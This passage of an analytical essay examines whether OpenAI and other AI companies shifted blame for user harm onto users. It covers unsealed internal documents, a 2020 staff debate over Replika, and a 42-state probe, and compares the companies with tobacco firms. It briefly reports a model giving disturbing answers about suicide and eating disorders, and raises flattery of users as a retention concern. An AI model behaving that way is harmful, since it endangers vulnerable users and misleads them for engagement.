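The AI company documents made public so far concern matters other than who is responsible for harm to users. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes evidence, unsealed by a court in September 2026, that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had privately warned that their products could replace journalism. The documents show that people inside the companies foresaw harm to publishers, but they are not evidence that the companies planned to hold users responsible for harm to themselves.

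Internal messages and interviews in the *Times* investigation show that OpenAI's staff debated in 2020 whether the companion app Replika should keep using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing answers about suicide and eating disorders, and thought the arrangement was risky. Others said that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

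That debate helps both sides. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", which would hurt OpenAI if a court agreed. But employees were defending adults' freedom in private years before anyone sued over ChatGPT, so at least some of them probably believed in it. Tobacco companies started arguing that smoking was a choice when regulation and lawsuits threatened them. The investigation shows that OpenAI weighed safety against growth and sometimes chose growth. It does not report anyone proposing to blame users to avoid a safeguard.

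Similar incentives could produce similar arguments without any copying. A company that faces a lawsuit can save money by pointing to the customer's conduct, and its lawyers will raise every defence the law allows. Executives who want fewer restrictions will talk about freedom. Chater and Loewenstein made this point about companies in general when they said their theory did not require a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril, despite his interest in the Plaza Hotel meeting, also thinks AI executives probably saw the power of the extinction story and used it, rather than agreeing on it in secret.

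Habits can also spread between industries when people change jobs. OpenAI had to hire thousands of employees quickly after ChatGPT became popular, and many came from technology companies that design their products to keep people looking at a screen. They may have brought those companies' ways of measuring success with them, without anyone deciding to imitate social media or tobacco companies.

More evidence may emerge soon. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on flattery, child safety, advertising and user retention in June 2026. The families' lawyers in San Francisco can also seek internal documents. The most useful documents would show what happened when staff proposed a safeguard. If managers rejected it because it didn't work or blocked too many harmless conversations, the company would have a good answer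 to the charge of deflection. But the resemblance to tobacco would be much harder to deny if they rejected it because it would reduce use, and warned users instead.
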